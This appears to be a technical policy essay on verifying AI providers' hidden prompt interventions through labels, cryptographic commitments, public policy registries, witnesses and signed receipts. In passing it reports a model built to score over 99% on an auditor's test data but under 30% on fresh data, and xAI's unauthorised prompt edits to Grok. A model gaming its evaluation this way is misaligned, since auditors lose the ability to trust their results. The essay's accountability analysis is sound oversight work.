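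*Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) points out that Facebook and Instagram described extensive fully automated moderation in their own reports but marked no decisions as fully automated in the database. It attributes this discrepancy to self-reporting and to a form that lets platforms comply with minimal details. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) notes that platforms formally met the requirements while omitting many optional but informative fields.

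The EU has since introduced a common format for the platforms' periodic reports. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) compares the first reports in this format, which cover the second half of 2025, with the database. This comparison is possible because platforms describe the same decisions in both. If an AI provider reports its interventions only through labels, outsiders have nothing to compare the labels with.

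This evidence only partly applies to AI. A person whose post disappears can see what the platform removed and judge whether the reason fits, but a user whose prompt was changed cannot see the change and so has to rely more on the label. The EU's system is also backed by legal penalties, whereas Anthropic chose its categories voluntarily.

### Reporting totals in bands

A provider could also publish how often it applies each label, and it might give ranges instead of exact numbers to avoid helping attackers. American companies already report ranges for national security letters, which are FBI demands for customer records that usually come with a secrecy order. Under the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015, a company may report these letters separately from secret court orders in bands of 1,000 for each half year. It may use narrower bands of 250 if it combines all national security demands into one total,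 so it has to give up detail about the kind of demand to report a more precise number.

The lowest band starts at zero, so a company that received one letter and a company that received 900 can both publish "0–999". Twitter sued in 2014 for permission to publish more exact figures and lost on appeal in 2023.

Bands would work reasonably well for reporting the total number of interventions across an AI service with millions of users, but they would be useless to a single customer with three altered requests a month, whose count would always fall in the lowest band.

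### How a provider could game its labels

A provider can follow every formal rule and still use labels to mislead. The easiest way is to put awkward cases in the catch-all category, as Facebook effectively did with section 3.2. To discourage this, a provider could publish the share of interventions it files under "general_harms" or null, and commit to creating a new category when that share passes, say, 10%. It could still stay below the limit by misfiling cases under more specific categories.

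A respectable label can also hide a commercial motive. Anthropic defended the restriction in its frontier-development category partly on national security grounds, but its documentation also refers to commercial terms that protect it from competitors. Anthropic was fairly candid about this, but a less candid provider could file the same requests under "cyber", and users would think it was only preventing attacks when it was also protecting its business.

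A notice that cites the exact clause of a public policy makes mislabelling harder, because users can tell a rule against competing products from a rule against malware. But a provider with mixed motives can state only the respectable one when it writes the clause. Outsiders could catch cruder mislabelling by checking a sample of real cases against the published definitions, if the provider gives them access.

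Billing can also give a provider a reason to prefer one label over another. Fable 5.1 costs $10 per million input tokens (words or parts of words). If a classifier refuses a 100,000-token request before any output, the customer pays $1 under "bio" and nothing under "cyber". Anthropic says in its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) that it charges in the categories where it measures few false positives, and in its documentation that the charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards. There is no sign that Anthropic chooses labels to make money, but the DNA sequencer example shows that some requests fit both categories, and a provider could choose the one it charges for. Always giving ambiguous requests the free label would remove this incentive.

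The provider can also keep the label and change its meaning. In August Anthropic announced that it had narrowed its biology classifier, but it kept the label "bio". The new classifier reached Anthropic's own apps and platform on 6 August and was due to reach Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services later. In the meantime, the same request could get a "bio" refusal on one service and an answer on another. A developer who saw "bio" refusals drop over the summer might have attributed the drop to fewer biology requests rather than to the new classifier.

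Additions to the list are harder to trace. The release notes record when Anthropic added "reasoning_extraction", but from June to 9 November they have no entry for adding "frontier_llm" or "general_harms". A version number in each label, linked to a dated list of changes, would help. Google goes further and does not update its adjustable cloud filters for model versions it has already released. This makes labels comparable over time, but it would be a bad policy when a filter urgently needs a fix. In either case, users have to trust that the filter changed only when the version number did.

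A provider can make its statistics look better by splitting or merging categories. Suppose it made 4,500 copyright interventions in six months and reports in bands of 1,000. With one category, it would publish "4,000–4,999". If it splits the category into lyrics, books, films, images and software, with 900 cases each, it can publish "0–999" five times. Merging categories can hide a sudden rise in one of them within a larger total.

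A provider could counter both tricks by always publishing the overall total and by reporting under both the old and new lists for a year after any change. Having a regulator or standards body control the list would be better still. The European database suggests that this would only partly help, because platforms there often chose the vaguest option the Commission's form allowed. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) tries to recover more specific reasons afterwards by using language models to match the database's categories with the platforms' own terms, but this cannot restore facts that a platform never recorded.

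### The song labelled "copyright"

Suppose the reply in the song example now carries the label "copyright". The user no longer has to wonder whether the model is bad at the language, and can stop rewording the request. They can look for a licensed translation or ask what a particular verse means. If they wrote the song themselves, they can report a specific mistake. If the same label appears on several of their own songs, they have evidence that the classifier reacts to text that looks like lyrics, regardless of who owns it.

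A category label informs the user only if it is true. The provider could attach "copyright" to a reply after adding an instruction to promote a partner's music service, or after adding nothing. The user would see the same label in both cases, because nothing in the response connects it to the text that the model read.

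## What does a cryptographic commitment prove about a hidden prompt?

To be worth more than the provider's word, a label needs a tie to the text that the model read. A cryptographic commitment supplies part of that tie. It is a published value that fixes a secret text without revealing it, so that others can check the text later. The usual recipe hashes the text together with a salt, which is random data that the provider generates for the purpose:

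*C* = *H*(*text*, *salt*)

The provider publishes *C* and keeps the text and the salt secret. To open the commitment, the provider reveals both, and anyone who receives them can recompute the hash and compare it with *C*. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses this method in a scheme for auditing chatbot services.

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) requires a commitment *C* to be hiding, meaning that *C* reveals nothing about the text, and binding, meaning that nobody can feasibly open *C* to two different texts.

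In the song case, the provider would go through four steps:

1. **Commit.** On 1 March, before the reminder goes into use, the provider draws a random salt, computes *C* and publishes it.
2. **Use.** On 10 March the copyright classifier fires. The software adds the 40 words to the user's message and returns *C* with the reply, in a signed statement.
3. **Reveal.** On 1 September the provider hands over the text and the salt, either to an auditor or to everyone.
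4. **Check.** The recipient hashes them and compares the result with *C*.

A match proves that the provider had committed to this exact text by 1 March. As with a plain hash, a match doesn't prove that the model received the text on 10 March.

A commitment is only as binding as its hash function. In 2007 the cryptographers Marc Stevens, Arjen Lenstra and Benne de Weger prepared twelve documents that each named a different winner of the next US presidential election but all had the same MD5 hash. They published the hash and announced that they had predicted the winner, to show why people should stop relying on MD5, an old function already known to be weak. Nobody has publicly produced different documents with the same SHA-256 hash.

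### Guessing the text

Suppose the provider leaves out the salt and publishes the plain hash of the song reminder. A user lists a million plausible reminders, perhaps by varying the wording of an older version that leaked. A laptop can hash them all in about a second. If one matches the published hash, the user has found the secret text and confirmed that it is genuine, which an ordinary leak would not allow.

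A category alone is even easier to guess from its unsalted hash. Anthropic's API has five named categories and null, so anyone could identify the right one in at most six tries.

A 256-bit salt stops both attacks because the attacker would have to try every candidate text with about 10⁷⁷ possible salts. All the world's Bitcoin miners together compute roughly 10²¹ hashes per second, and at that rate testing a single candidate would take more than 10⁴⁸ years. A 32-bit salt is too short, because a graphics card that computes ten billion hashes per second could test all million reminders with every possible salt in five days.

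The salt also has to be random, since an attacker can reproduce one derived from the date. It has to stay secret until the opening, unlike the salts that websites use for stored passwords, which usually sit in the database next to the hash.

The way the software joins the parts before hashing can also make a commitment ambiguous. If it appends a version number directly to the reminder, a reminder ending in "Maximum number of lines to quote: 1" with version number 50 gives the same hash as the same reminder with a limit of 15 and version number 0. The provider could then choose between the two limits when it opened the commitment. A fixed format that marks where each part ends prevents this.

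### What to commit to

The provider could make one commitment for each policy and return the same *C* whenever the reminder applies. Two users could then compare their values of *C* to confirm that they received the same text, so the provider could not secretly give a journalist a harsher version. However, an attacker could also use the repeated values to sort requests by the reminder they trigger and to detect when the provider changes the wording.

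If the provider makes a new commitment with a fresh salt for each response, even identical texts produce unrelated values. Neither attackers nor honest users can then compare commitments to tell whether the text changed. The provider also has to store and protect far more salts. It could derive them all from one master key, but anyone who stole that key could test guesses about the text against every commitment.

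Neither choice requires much computing. A commitment takes microseconds to compute and occupies 32 bytes, so a service that answered a billion requests a day and altered 0.03% of them would produce less than 10 megabytes of commitments daily. The main expense is keeping the openings safe and paying people to check them.

A commitment to the text alone leaves the provider free to say later that the reminder belonged to a different category, or had been in force at a different time. It is better to commit to a full record, for example:

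- Text: the 40-word reminder
- Category: copyright
- Trigger: song lyrics detector, version 3, score of at least 0.8
- In force: 1 March to 31 August

After that, the provider can't relabel the reminder as a cybersecurity measure or claim a higher threshold than the one it wrote down. The drawback is that even a small change to the threshold requires a new commitment, which reveals that something has changed.

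The provider can also hash each field with a different salt, then hash the four results together to get *C*. To open only the category, it reveals the category, that field's salt and the other three hashes, and the user recomputes *C* from these. The user could learn the category and dates immediately, while only an auditor sees the text and the trigger.

### When to open it

If the provider publishes the hidden text after a fixed delay, anyone can check it against the commitment without asking permission. The provider must stop using the text by then or accept that attackers will read it. Publishing a reminder about song lyrics after six months would be harmless, but there may be no safe date for publishing a text that lists the warning signs of a weapons project.

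Providers do better to reveal such texts only on demand, to a court or an auditor. The public then has to trust that court or auditor, and a user with a complaint first has to persuade them to examine the text.

A commitment that the provider never opens proves almost nothing, because outsiders can't tell it from 256 random bits. A reasonable rule would require the provider to open commitments to ordinary policies after a fixed delay and let an auditor inspect dangerous ones, with no category permanently exempt.

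### Precedents from government secrecy

Computer scientists and lawyers worked on this problem for governments before chatbots were common. *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), by Joshua Kroll and six co-authors, deals with public bodies that make decisions by computer and have reasons to keep their rules secret. For example, a tax authority can't reveal exactly how it picks returns to audit, because cheats would adapt. Anthropic made a similar argument about probing when it defended its hidden safeguards.

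In the paper's design, the agency commits to its decision rule before it decides any cases. With each decision, it publishes commitments to the data it used and a zero-knowledge proof that applying the committed rule to that data produces that decision. People can then check that the agency applied the same rule, chosen in advance, to everyone, which the paper calls procedural regularity. The proof doesn't show whether the rule is fair. To judge that, a court or oversight body would have to open the commitment and read the rule.

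*Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (Shafi Goldwasser and Sunoo Park, 2017) addresses cases where the law itself may be secret. An agency posts commitments to its records on a blockchain, so that it can't back-date them, and proves in zero knowledge that the records comply with a rule that also stays hidden. In one variant, the agency pays a fee that depends on the secret content, such as a fee for a violation, without revealing what it did. A provider could similarly pay for each unjustified intervention, if the parties could define "unjustified" precisely enough for a proof.

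*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (2018), by Frankle, Park, Goldwasser and two others, applies these tools to sealed surveillance orders from American judges. Judges, investigators and technology companies each publish commitments to what they ordered, requested or handed over. They then prove in zero knowledge that their accounts agree, and the courts jointly compute national statistics without disclosing each court's figures. The researchers built and tested prototypes, and found them efficient enough for the whole federal judiciary. The proofs and joint statistics take nearly all the computing, since the commitments are only short calculations.

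In the surveillance scheme, if a company handed over more data than the judge allowed, its commitment would be inconsistent with the judge's. An AI provider's scheme would lack this check. In the song case, the provider wrote the reminder, ran the classifier and the model, and kept the log, so no second party has a record that could contradict the provider's.

### Anthropic's sealed vulnerabilities

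Anthropic has itself used commitments for undisclosed software flaws. In April 2026, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. More than 99% of the flaws had no patch yet, so describing them would have helped attackers. As partial evidence, they published 15 hashes of reports and working attacks on targets including web browsers, a smartphone's lock screen and the Linux kernel.

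Anthropic promised to replace each hash with the document behind it within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers. The post still showed the hashes on 17 July, but this was not a breach, because the deadline had not passed for anything reported after early March. It is unclear whether Anthropic has since published the documents behind those 15 hashes.

A much bigger set followed in May, when Anthropic started a public ledger of commitments to flaws it had reported or planned to report. On 2 November the ledger had 7,349 entries (Anthropic, 2026). At first an entry shows only a hash and a date. Anthropic adds a status and severity once the report has gone out, then names the project and publishes the full record when the disclosure period ends. The 15 hashes from April are hard to trace in the ledger because it uses a longer hash and a different document format.

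The format is a good model for hidden prompts. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company hashes a structured document with its fields in a fixed order, which avoids the problem with the version number. The fields include the description, the steps to reproduce the flaw and the severity ratings at the time. If an outside firm later revises its rating, the page shows the new rating beside the original. The listed fields don't include a salt. This matters little for a long technical report, whose exact wording nobody is likely to guess, but a provider shouldn't omit the salt when hashing a 40-word reminder.

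Anthropic has opened some of these commitments. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined the ledger about five months after the April announcement, when it had 2,736 entries. He counted 202 fixed flaws in 113 projects that Anthropic had named. Another 245 entries were withdrawn, and most of the rest were flaws that the company had reported but not yet revealed. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, but anyone can repeat his count.

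The openings made independent checks possible. Where both ratings were available, Claude had rated 91.5% of the flaws as critical or high, and the maintainers had rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers apply rules specific to their projects, so the gap doesn't prove that Claude was wrong. But critics could measure the gap only because Anthropic had disclosed its own ratings alongside the maintainers' ratings.

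The timetable worked less well. In June, Garrity (2026, *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*) found ten flaws that were still sealed after the 90-day limit. It was hard to say whether they were overdue, because the policy also mentions a 45-day wait after a patch, a 14-day extension for maintainers who are making progress, and changes to deadlines in extenuating circumstances. A provider that commits to hidden prompts should put one opening date in the record.

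Anthropic takes the ledger's "date committed" from its own records and warns that it can be earlier than the date it computed or first listed the hash. That date proves nothing by itself, because a commitment binds the provider only once someone outside the company has a copy of *C*. Users should therefore date the commitment from the day they received *C* or the day an independent party recorded it.

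### What the match leaves open

Carlini and colleagues point out in a footnote that the hashed files "could be empty". Users likewise can't rule out that a hidden prompt is empty until the provider opens the commitment by revealing the text. The provider could commit to an empty prompt, return its hash with every reply and label it "copyright".

Even after the provider opens the commitment, someone has to read the text and judge whether it fits the label. If the text recommends a partner's music service, the commitment has worked as intended because the provider can't deny the text, but the user has been misled for six months.

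Judging whether a text is benign is harder still. "Apply the current guidance on partner content" sounds innocent but could have almost any effect. Luck and colleagues demonstrated a related problem with whole models by building one that scored over 99% on the auditor's test data and less than 30% on fresh data of the same kind. A commitment would have shown that the provider used the model the auditor had approved, but customers would still have got a bad model. Auditors who test a hidden reminder should therefore use messages that the provider hasn't seen.

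### How a provider could game its commitments

A provider could commit to many versions of a reminder, from mild to strict, and open the mild one when a journalist asks, whichever version it used. To prevent this, the provider has to name one commitment in its signed statement with each response, before it knows who will complain. It should also have to account for every commitment it ever made. In the audits described by Guo et al., the provider likewise commits before it learns which responses the auditor wants to examine.

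When Anthropic edits the details of a flaw, it adds a new entry with a new hash and marks the old entry as withdrawn. If this happens before the flaw is revealed, the public never sees more of the old version than its hash and date. Anthropic has good reasons for this procedure, such as duplicates and mistaken findings. But a provider of hidden prompts could use it to hide an embarrassing text, so an auditor should be able to open withdrawn commitments as well.

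A provider might commit to a text that tells the reader nothing. The text could refer to another document that the provider can rewrite at any time, or it could be encrypted with a key that the provider withholds. The rules should therefore require the provider to commit to the exact words that the model receives, complete and readable, and an auditor should confirm this when the provider makes the commitment.

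This problem is harder with a steering vector. A provider can hash the vector's thousands of numbers as easily as a sentence, but nobody could tell what the vector does by reading them. The provider should also give the auditor the strength setting and let them compare the model's answers with and without the vector.

A provider could avoid scrutiny by claiming that it still has the reminder but lost the salt, because without the salt nobody can check the text against *C*. To prevent this, the provider deposits the opening (the text and salt) with an independent organisation when it commits. The organisation must recompute the hash before accepting the deposit, to confirm that the opening matches *C*. To reduce the risk of a leak, the provider can split the opening among five organisations so that any three can reconstruct it but any two learn nothing about it.

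The provider may refuse to open the commitment, citing security or a pending lawsuit. Escrow helps here too, if the contract requires the holder to release the text on a set date whether or not the provider agrees. Otherwise, there has to be a penalty for refusing. A regulator could fine the provider or keep its deposit, but a provider will prefer a fine of $1 million to an opening that would cost it $10 million. A better penalty is for a court or arbitrator to accept the user's account of what the hidden text did if the provider doesn't open the commitment by the deadline. American judges can already tell a jury to presume that electronic evidence was unfavorable to a party that deliberately destroyed it.

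A provider can also reveal the committed text and later take it down. Anthropic's rules allow for this when the company cancels the reveal of a flaw after publication. The page then keeps the hash and the identifiers but withholds the report. People who saved the document can still check it against the hash, so journalists and auditors should keep their own copies.

### How long the secret has to keep

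Anyone can copy a published commitment today and attack it decades later, so hiding has to last as long as the text is sensitive. That may be a few months for a song reminder and much longer for instructions about weapons. Binding only has to last until the commitment is opened. A new method for making pairs of texts with the same hash would not by itself let a provider change an old commitment. The provider would have to find a second text that matches the one already committed, which is much harder.

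A longer salt improves hiding. If the hash behaves like a random function, then with a 256-bit salt and a 256-bit hash, a wrong text has on average one salt that produces the same *C*, and about 63% of wrong texts have at least one. An attacker with unlimited computing power could therefore rule out only a little over a third of the million candidate reminders. With a 512-bit salt, practically every text has an enormous number of matching salts, so the attacker learns almost nothing. The provider can't use these matches to cheat as long as finding even one is infeasible.

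Recent advances in cryptanalysis by AI make these questions more pressing. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and a new attack on a shortened version of the AES cipher. Neither attack affects systems in use. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that the HAWK result is easy to check because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys. Checking the AES result takes more expert work.

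Less is public about the discoveries that followed. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that unreleased models at both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement does not identify any algorithm, method or exact date, and it describes the findings as no immediate threat to the public. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported that the companies have not cracked encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power.

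The joint statement also says that the findings do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. Those standards rely heavily on hash functions from the SHA-2 and SHA-3 families, and one standard builds its signatures from hashes alone. If the standards are unaffected, the new weaknesses probably don't extend to the hash functions used in commitments.

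The signature on the provider's statement may be more vulnerable to quantum attacks, since many services still use older signature schemes that the post-quantum standards are meant to replace. If outsiders learned to forge such a signature, the provider could plausibly disown a statement that a user had saved. The provider should therefore sign with one of the new standards from the start.

A provider also needs a way to change methods later. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the US National Security Agency stressed the ability to switch algorithms in its advice of 2 December. To preserve binding, a provider can commit to the same record again with a stronger hash while the old one is still sound, and let an auditor confirm that both commitments are to the same record. It can't repair hiding this way, because the old commitment remains public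 and anyone may already have a copy.

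## How can a hidden policy be tied to one public list and one response?

A provider that sends commitments to one user at a time could send everyone a different one, and nobody would know how many hidden texts exist or when the provider wrote them. A policy registry removes some of this freedom by publicly listing a commitment to each hidden text or rule the provider may apply, along with its category. The user's software can check that the commitment *C* it received with a reply is on the list, and anyone can count the entries and see when the provider added them.

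A transparency log would make a better registry than an ordinary web page, which the provider could later edit. The log is a public record. The provider can only add entries to it, and anyone can check its history for changes. Most of these logs use a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of many entries into a single hash.

### How a Merkle tree works

Suppose the provider has eight hidden policies and the song reminder is the third. The provider's software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs (the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on) to get four hashes. The software repeats this pairing to get two hashes, then one, called the root. The root is 32 bytes long however many entries there are, and it changes if anyone alters a single character in any entry. The provider signs the root together with the time and the number of entries.

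To prove that the song reminder is on the list, the provider sends three hashes: the hash of entry 4, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. The user's software then rebuilds the root:

1. It hashes entry 3.
2. It combines the result with the hash of entry 4.
3. It combines that with the hash of entries 1 and 2.
4. It combines that with the hash of entries 5 to 8.

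If the result equals the signed root, entry 3 is on the list. The provider can't feasibly find three hashes that make a missing entry pass this test. This is called an inclusion proof, and doubling the list adds only one hash to it. A registry of 1,024 policies needs 10 hashes, or 320 bytes, and a log with about a billion entries needs 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

The saving hardly matters for the policies themselves, because their 1,024 commitments take up 32 kilobytes and anyone could download the whole list. It would matter more if the provider also kept a log with one entry for every signed statement it sends to users. At a billion replies a day, the hashes alone would add more than 30 gigabytes daily, but a phone could still check its own entry with 960 bytes.

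The tree also lets the provider prove that today's list contains all of yesterday's entries, unchanged and in the same order. If yesterday's list had only the first four policies, its root was the combined hash of entries 1 to 4. The provider sends the combined hash of entries 5 to 8, and the user's software combines it with yesterday's root to get today's root. If the provider had reworded the song reminder since yesterday, the two hashes would not produce today's signed root.

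This second kind of proof, a consistency proof, takes a few more hashes when the old list doesn't fill a neat half of the tree. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* gives an example in which growing from three entries to seven takes four hashes. A list of 1,024 entries needs at most 11. With this proof in place, the provider can't quietly delete an embarrassing policy and can only add a new entry that marks the old one as retired.

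### Two logs already in use

Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. Companies called certification authorities issue these certificates, and sometimes issue one to the wrong person, who can then impersonate the site. The logs let the site's owner discover this, though they don't prevent it. When a log accepts a certificate, it returns a signed promise to publish it, and browsers can refuse certificates that come without one. Apple requires the logs it accepts to publish the certificate within 24 hours of that promise.

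A website's owner can read the log entries and knows which certificates they ordered, but someone reading a policy registry sees only a category, a date and 32 random-looking bytes. They might notice that the provider added forty "cyber" entries in a week, but not that one of them is for a policy that promotes a partner's products. An auditor who can open the commitments has to check what the policies say.

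Publishing entries also reveals some information. Laurie and colleagues warn that attackers can search certificate logs for domain names that would otherwise be hard to find. Similarly, attackers who saw a new "bio" entry would know that the provider had just changed its biology policies and that this was a good time to probe them. The provider could add its entries in monthly batches or mix in dummy entries.

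Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a log that is closer to a policy registry. Private Cloud Compute is the group of servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple records a hash of all the software on these servers in a public log and promises to publish the software within 90 days. A user's device sends data only to servers whose software matches an entry. The device relies on special hardware to learn what a server is running.

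Apple's devices won't send anything to an unlisted server. With a policy registry, the user learns which policy applied only when the answer arrives, after the provider already has the message. Apple also reveals the contents of every entry within three months, which would be unsafe for the most sensitive hidden texts.

### When users see different lists

A provider could keep two registries and show each to different people. Suppose journalists see a list of 1,024 policies, while a few targeted customers see the same list with one entry swapped for a harsher policy. Both lists have valid roots and proofs, and each grows correctly from day to day. This is known as a split view, and nobody who sees only one of the lists can detect it. Laurie and colleagues concede that a log's operator could do this, so they still treat each log as a trusted third party.

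Users can catch a provider that keeps two lists by comparing the roots it signed. If two users hold signed roots for lists of the same length and the roots differ, the signatures prove that the provider kept two lists, and the provider can't deny them. The comparison takes only 32 bytes, so software could do it automatically whenever two users are in contact. A-SIT, an Austrian centre for information security, notes that this approach needs broad participation. A provider that deceives one customer takes little risk if that customer never compares roots with anyone.

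*VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to one person's devices. The user and the AI service both sign a root that covers all the user's conversations. The user's phone and laptop then exchange these roots over an encrypted channel, so the service can't show a different history on each. For 21 kilobytes of conversation text, the extra data increased storage by 0.9%. This works for the visible record of a conversation, but a provider could show the same false policy registry on both devices, so users would have to compare registries with other people.

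Another solution is to have independent servers, called witnesses, compare the roots. Under the *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, a witness stores the newest root it has signed for each log. When the log sends a new root, it must also send a consistency proof from the old one. The witness adds its signature and the time only if the proof is correct. If a log sends a different root for a list of the same length, the witness does not sign it. The witness may keep the request, since the log's signature on it could be evidence of cheating.

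One witness can confirm that it has seen only one growing list. To rule out a second list, the user's software should require signatures from several witnesses. Suppose there are 15 witnesses and the software requires 10 signatures. Any two groups of 10 share at least 2 × 10 − 15 = 5 witnesses. An honest witness never signs two conflicting roots, so the provider would need at least five dishonest witnesses to maintain two lists. If the software required only eight signatures, one dishonest witness could be enough.

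This calculation assumes that users and auditors rely on the same 15 witnesses. If they don't, the provider could show each group a different list. It could also show auditors an old list that lacks the newest policies. The protocol describes this problem as unsolved, though rejecting roots older than a day would help with old lists.

Witnesses don't read the entries. According to transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, they can confirm that everyone sees the same entry, but not that the entry is legitimate. It also reports that custodians in various places run 15 dedicated witness devices. TrustFabric, a team at Google, operates the network, so users would be relying on the reputation of one organisation rather than 15.

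TrustFabric offers public witnesses for testing and is preparing one for production use, according to transparency.dev. The network operator IPng is at the same stage, but it has tested a witness with 50,000 logs and 600 requests per second (IPng's *Certificate Transparency*). A policy registry that changed a few times a day would add little to that load.

### xAI's published prompts

A public list can be consistent and still have little to do with what the model reads. In February 2025, for example, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, received an instruction to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Users found the instruction because xAI let them read Grok's prompt. xAI removed it, and co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had added it without asking anyone (Fortune (2025)).

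On 14 May, another unauthorised change directed Grok to give a specific answer on a political topic. xAI then promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, so that the public could review every change (VentureBeat).

In July Grok posted antisemitic remarks, and xAI blamed several lines in its prompt, including one that told Grok it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, couldn't find that line in the history of the published prompts. xAI updated the published prompts on GitHub by hand, and he suggested updating them automatically whenever a new prompt went into use. The company did keep publishing changes, and within days it had added instructions to stop Grok from looking up opinions about itself (Willison, 2025).

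Users had no reliable way to check the page against the model. They could ask Grok for its prompt, but the most expensive version, Grok 4 Heavy, didn't show it. Willison first thought this was a deliberate block, then found signs of a display error, and concluded that outsiders couldn't tell which it was.

xAI's list failed because it was incomplete and because nothing connected a particular answer to a particular version. A Merkle tree would not have solved this, since GitHub already stores each version with a hash that depends on the earlier ones, so anyone with a copy can detect a rewritten history. If xAI had sent each answer with a signed hash of the prompt behind it, users could have looked for that hash in the published history, and in July they might have noticed that it was missing before xAI explained anything.

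### Signing one request and its answer

*AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes a way to attach such a signed statement to existing AI services. Guan was responding to a market of unofficial resellers of AI models. In an audit Guan cites, nearly 46% of the resellers' access points failed a test of whether they ran the advertised model.

The user's program starts by adding a field to its request that asks for a signed statement. It can mark the statement as required, in which case a service that can't provide one should return an error instead of an unsigned answer. The service then computes up to three hashes:

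- **The request the user sent.** AEX first converts it to a standard format, so that differences in spacing or field order don't change the hash.
- **The request the service executed**, if some software rewrote it on the way. This hash is optional.
- **The output**, in the form the user receives.

The service signs the policy, the list and the response together. Any program that rewrites the request can add its own signed note, with the request's hash before and after the change and the name of a policy. The notes must form an unbroken chain from the user's request to the executed one. In the song case, the safety software would sign a note for the copyright reminder.

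AEX handles the output in a similar way. Chatbots usually send an answer in pieces, so AEX numbers each piece and links its hash to the previous one. If anyone deletes, adds or reorders pieces after the service has hashed them, the final hash will not match. But a provider's output filter acts before the hashing, so an answer the filter has cut still passes every check unless the filter also signs a note about the change.

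AEX is weak at hiding text because both request hashes include the same random number, which the user chose. The user also knows their own message, so if the reminder is the only hidden part of the executed request, they can test guesses at its wording against the hash, as they could with an unsalted one. Guan designed this hash for rewriting that a service is willing to explain in public. To keep a reminder secret, a provider would have to add a salt that the user doesn't know.

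Guan built a prototype and ran it 20 times in each of five situations. All 100 statements passed verification. The median check took 0.5 milliseconds for a simple answer and 1.5 milliseconds for a rewritten answer that arrived in pieces. In separate tests, the software detected tampering and cut-off answers. The tests ran on one computer, with a simple simulator in place of a language model, so they are weak evidence of how a large service would perform under load. Still, hashing and signing are fast enough that speed is unlikely to be the obstacle.

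More importantly, Guan says that AEX doesn't rule out a hidden prompt. It also doesn't prove that a particular model produced the answer or that the answer is true. If the signing service is malicious, its signature proves only that it signed the statement.

### A receipt for the song request

A receipt is a signed statement that the provider returns with one response, naming the policy commitments it applied. It can use AEX's hashes and add a link to the registry. For the song request of 10 March, it might look like this:

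| Field | Content | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Nonce | A random number from the user's software | Shows that the receipt is new |
| Time | 10 March, 14:02:31 UTC | Shows which registry applied |
| Request | Hash of the user's message and the nonce | Ties the receipt to these lyrics |
| Policy | *C*, "copyright" | Names the reminder |
| Action | Text added to the user's message | Separates a reminder from a block or fallback |
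| Registry | Root for 1,024 entries, with 10 hashes | Proves that *C* is on the public list |
| Model input | Salted commitment to everything the model read | Fixes what the provider must later show an auditor |
| Model | Name and version | Reveals a fallback |
| Reply | Hash of the text the user received | Ties the receipt to this answer |
| Signature | Covers all the fields above | Stops the provider from disowning them |

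Without a nonce, the provider could reuse an old receipt. Suppose the user sends the same lyrics on Monday and Tuesday and gets the same short refusal both times, but the provider added the reminder only on Tuesday. The provider could send Monday's clean receipt again, and every hash would match. The user's software prevents this by choosing a new nonce for each request and accepting only a signed receipt that contains it. Guan leaves the nonce optional in AEX so that older programs keep working, but it should be mandatory in receipts for hidden interventions.

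The nonce proves to the user that the receipt is fresh. It means little to a judge, who doesn't know when the user's software chose it. The time field gives the judge a date, so the judge can check whether the policy was on the public list at that moment.

When the reply arrives, the user's software makes these checks:

1. The signature is valid under the provider's public key, which the software obtained earlier and which is the same for all users.
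2. The nonce is the one it sent, and the time is within a few minutes of its own clock.
3. The request and reply hashes match what it sent and received.
4. *C* and the 10 hashes lead to the registry's root, and the category in the entry matches the label on the reply.
5. Enough witnesses have signed the root, and the list extends the last one the software saw.
6. The policy was already on the list before the request.

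The software then stores the receipt with the conversation. Someone other than the provider should write this software, since the provider's own app could display a green tick even if the checks failed.

With a current post-quantum signature of about 2.4 kilobytes, the receipt would be roughly 3 kilobytes. A billion replies a day would add about 3 terabytes, which a service of that size could handle. The witnesses' signatures would add much more, but they are the same for everyone, so the software needs to fetch them only when the registry changes.

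Software may still skip some checks, as browsers do with certificates. Sachde points out that browsers don't check whether a log has added every certificate it signed a promise to add, and instead require promises from two logs. A chat program could reasonably check the signature immediately and the registry overnight, but if no program ever checks the registry, the provider can invent entries.

A log format without an action field can miss the song case. *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, which develops internet standards, proposes a log format for refusals. The AI system records each request before any safety check, then records one outcome: a refusal, generated content or an error. A refusal can carry a category. The song request produced an answer, so it would count as generated content, which has no standard field for a reminder.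 The format allows extra fields, so a provider could add one.

### Loopholes in the registry

A provider could pad the registry with policies it never uses. If it registers 100,000 texts, from harmless to severe, it can choose any of them for a given user and the receipt will be valid. An auditor who spends ten minutes on each text would need about a month for 1,024 entries and eight years for 100,000.

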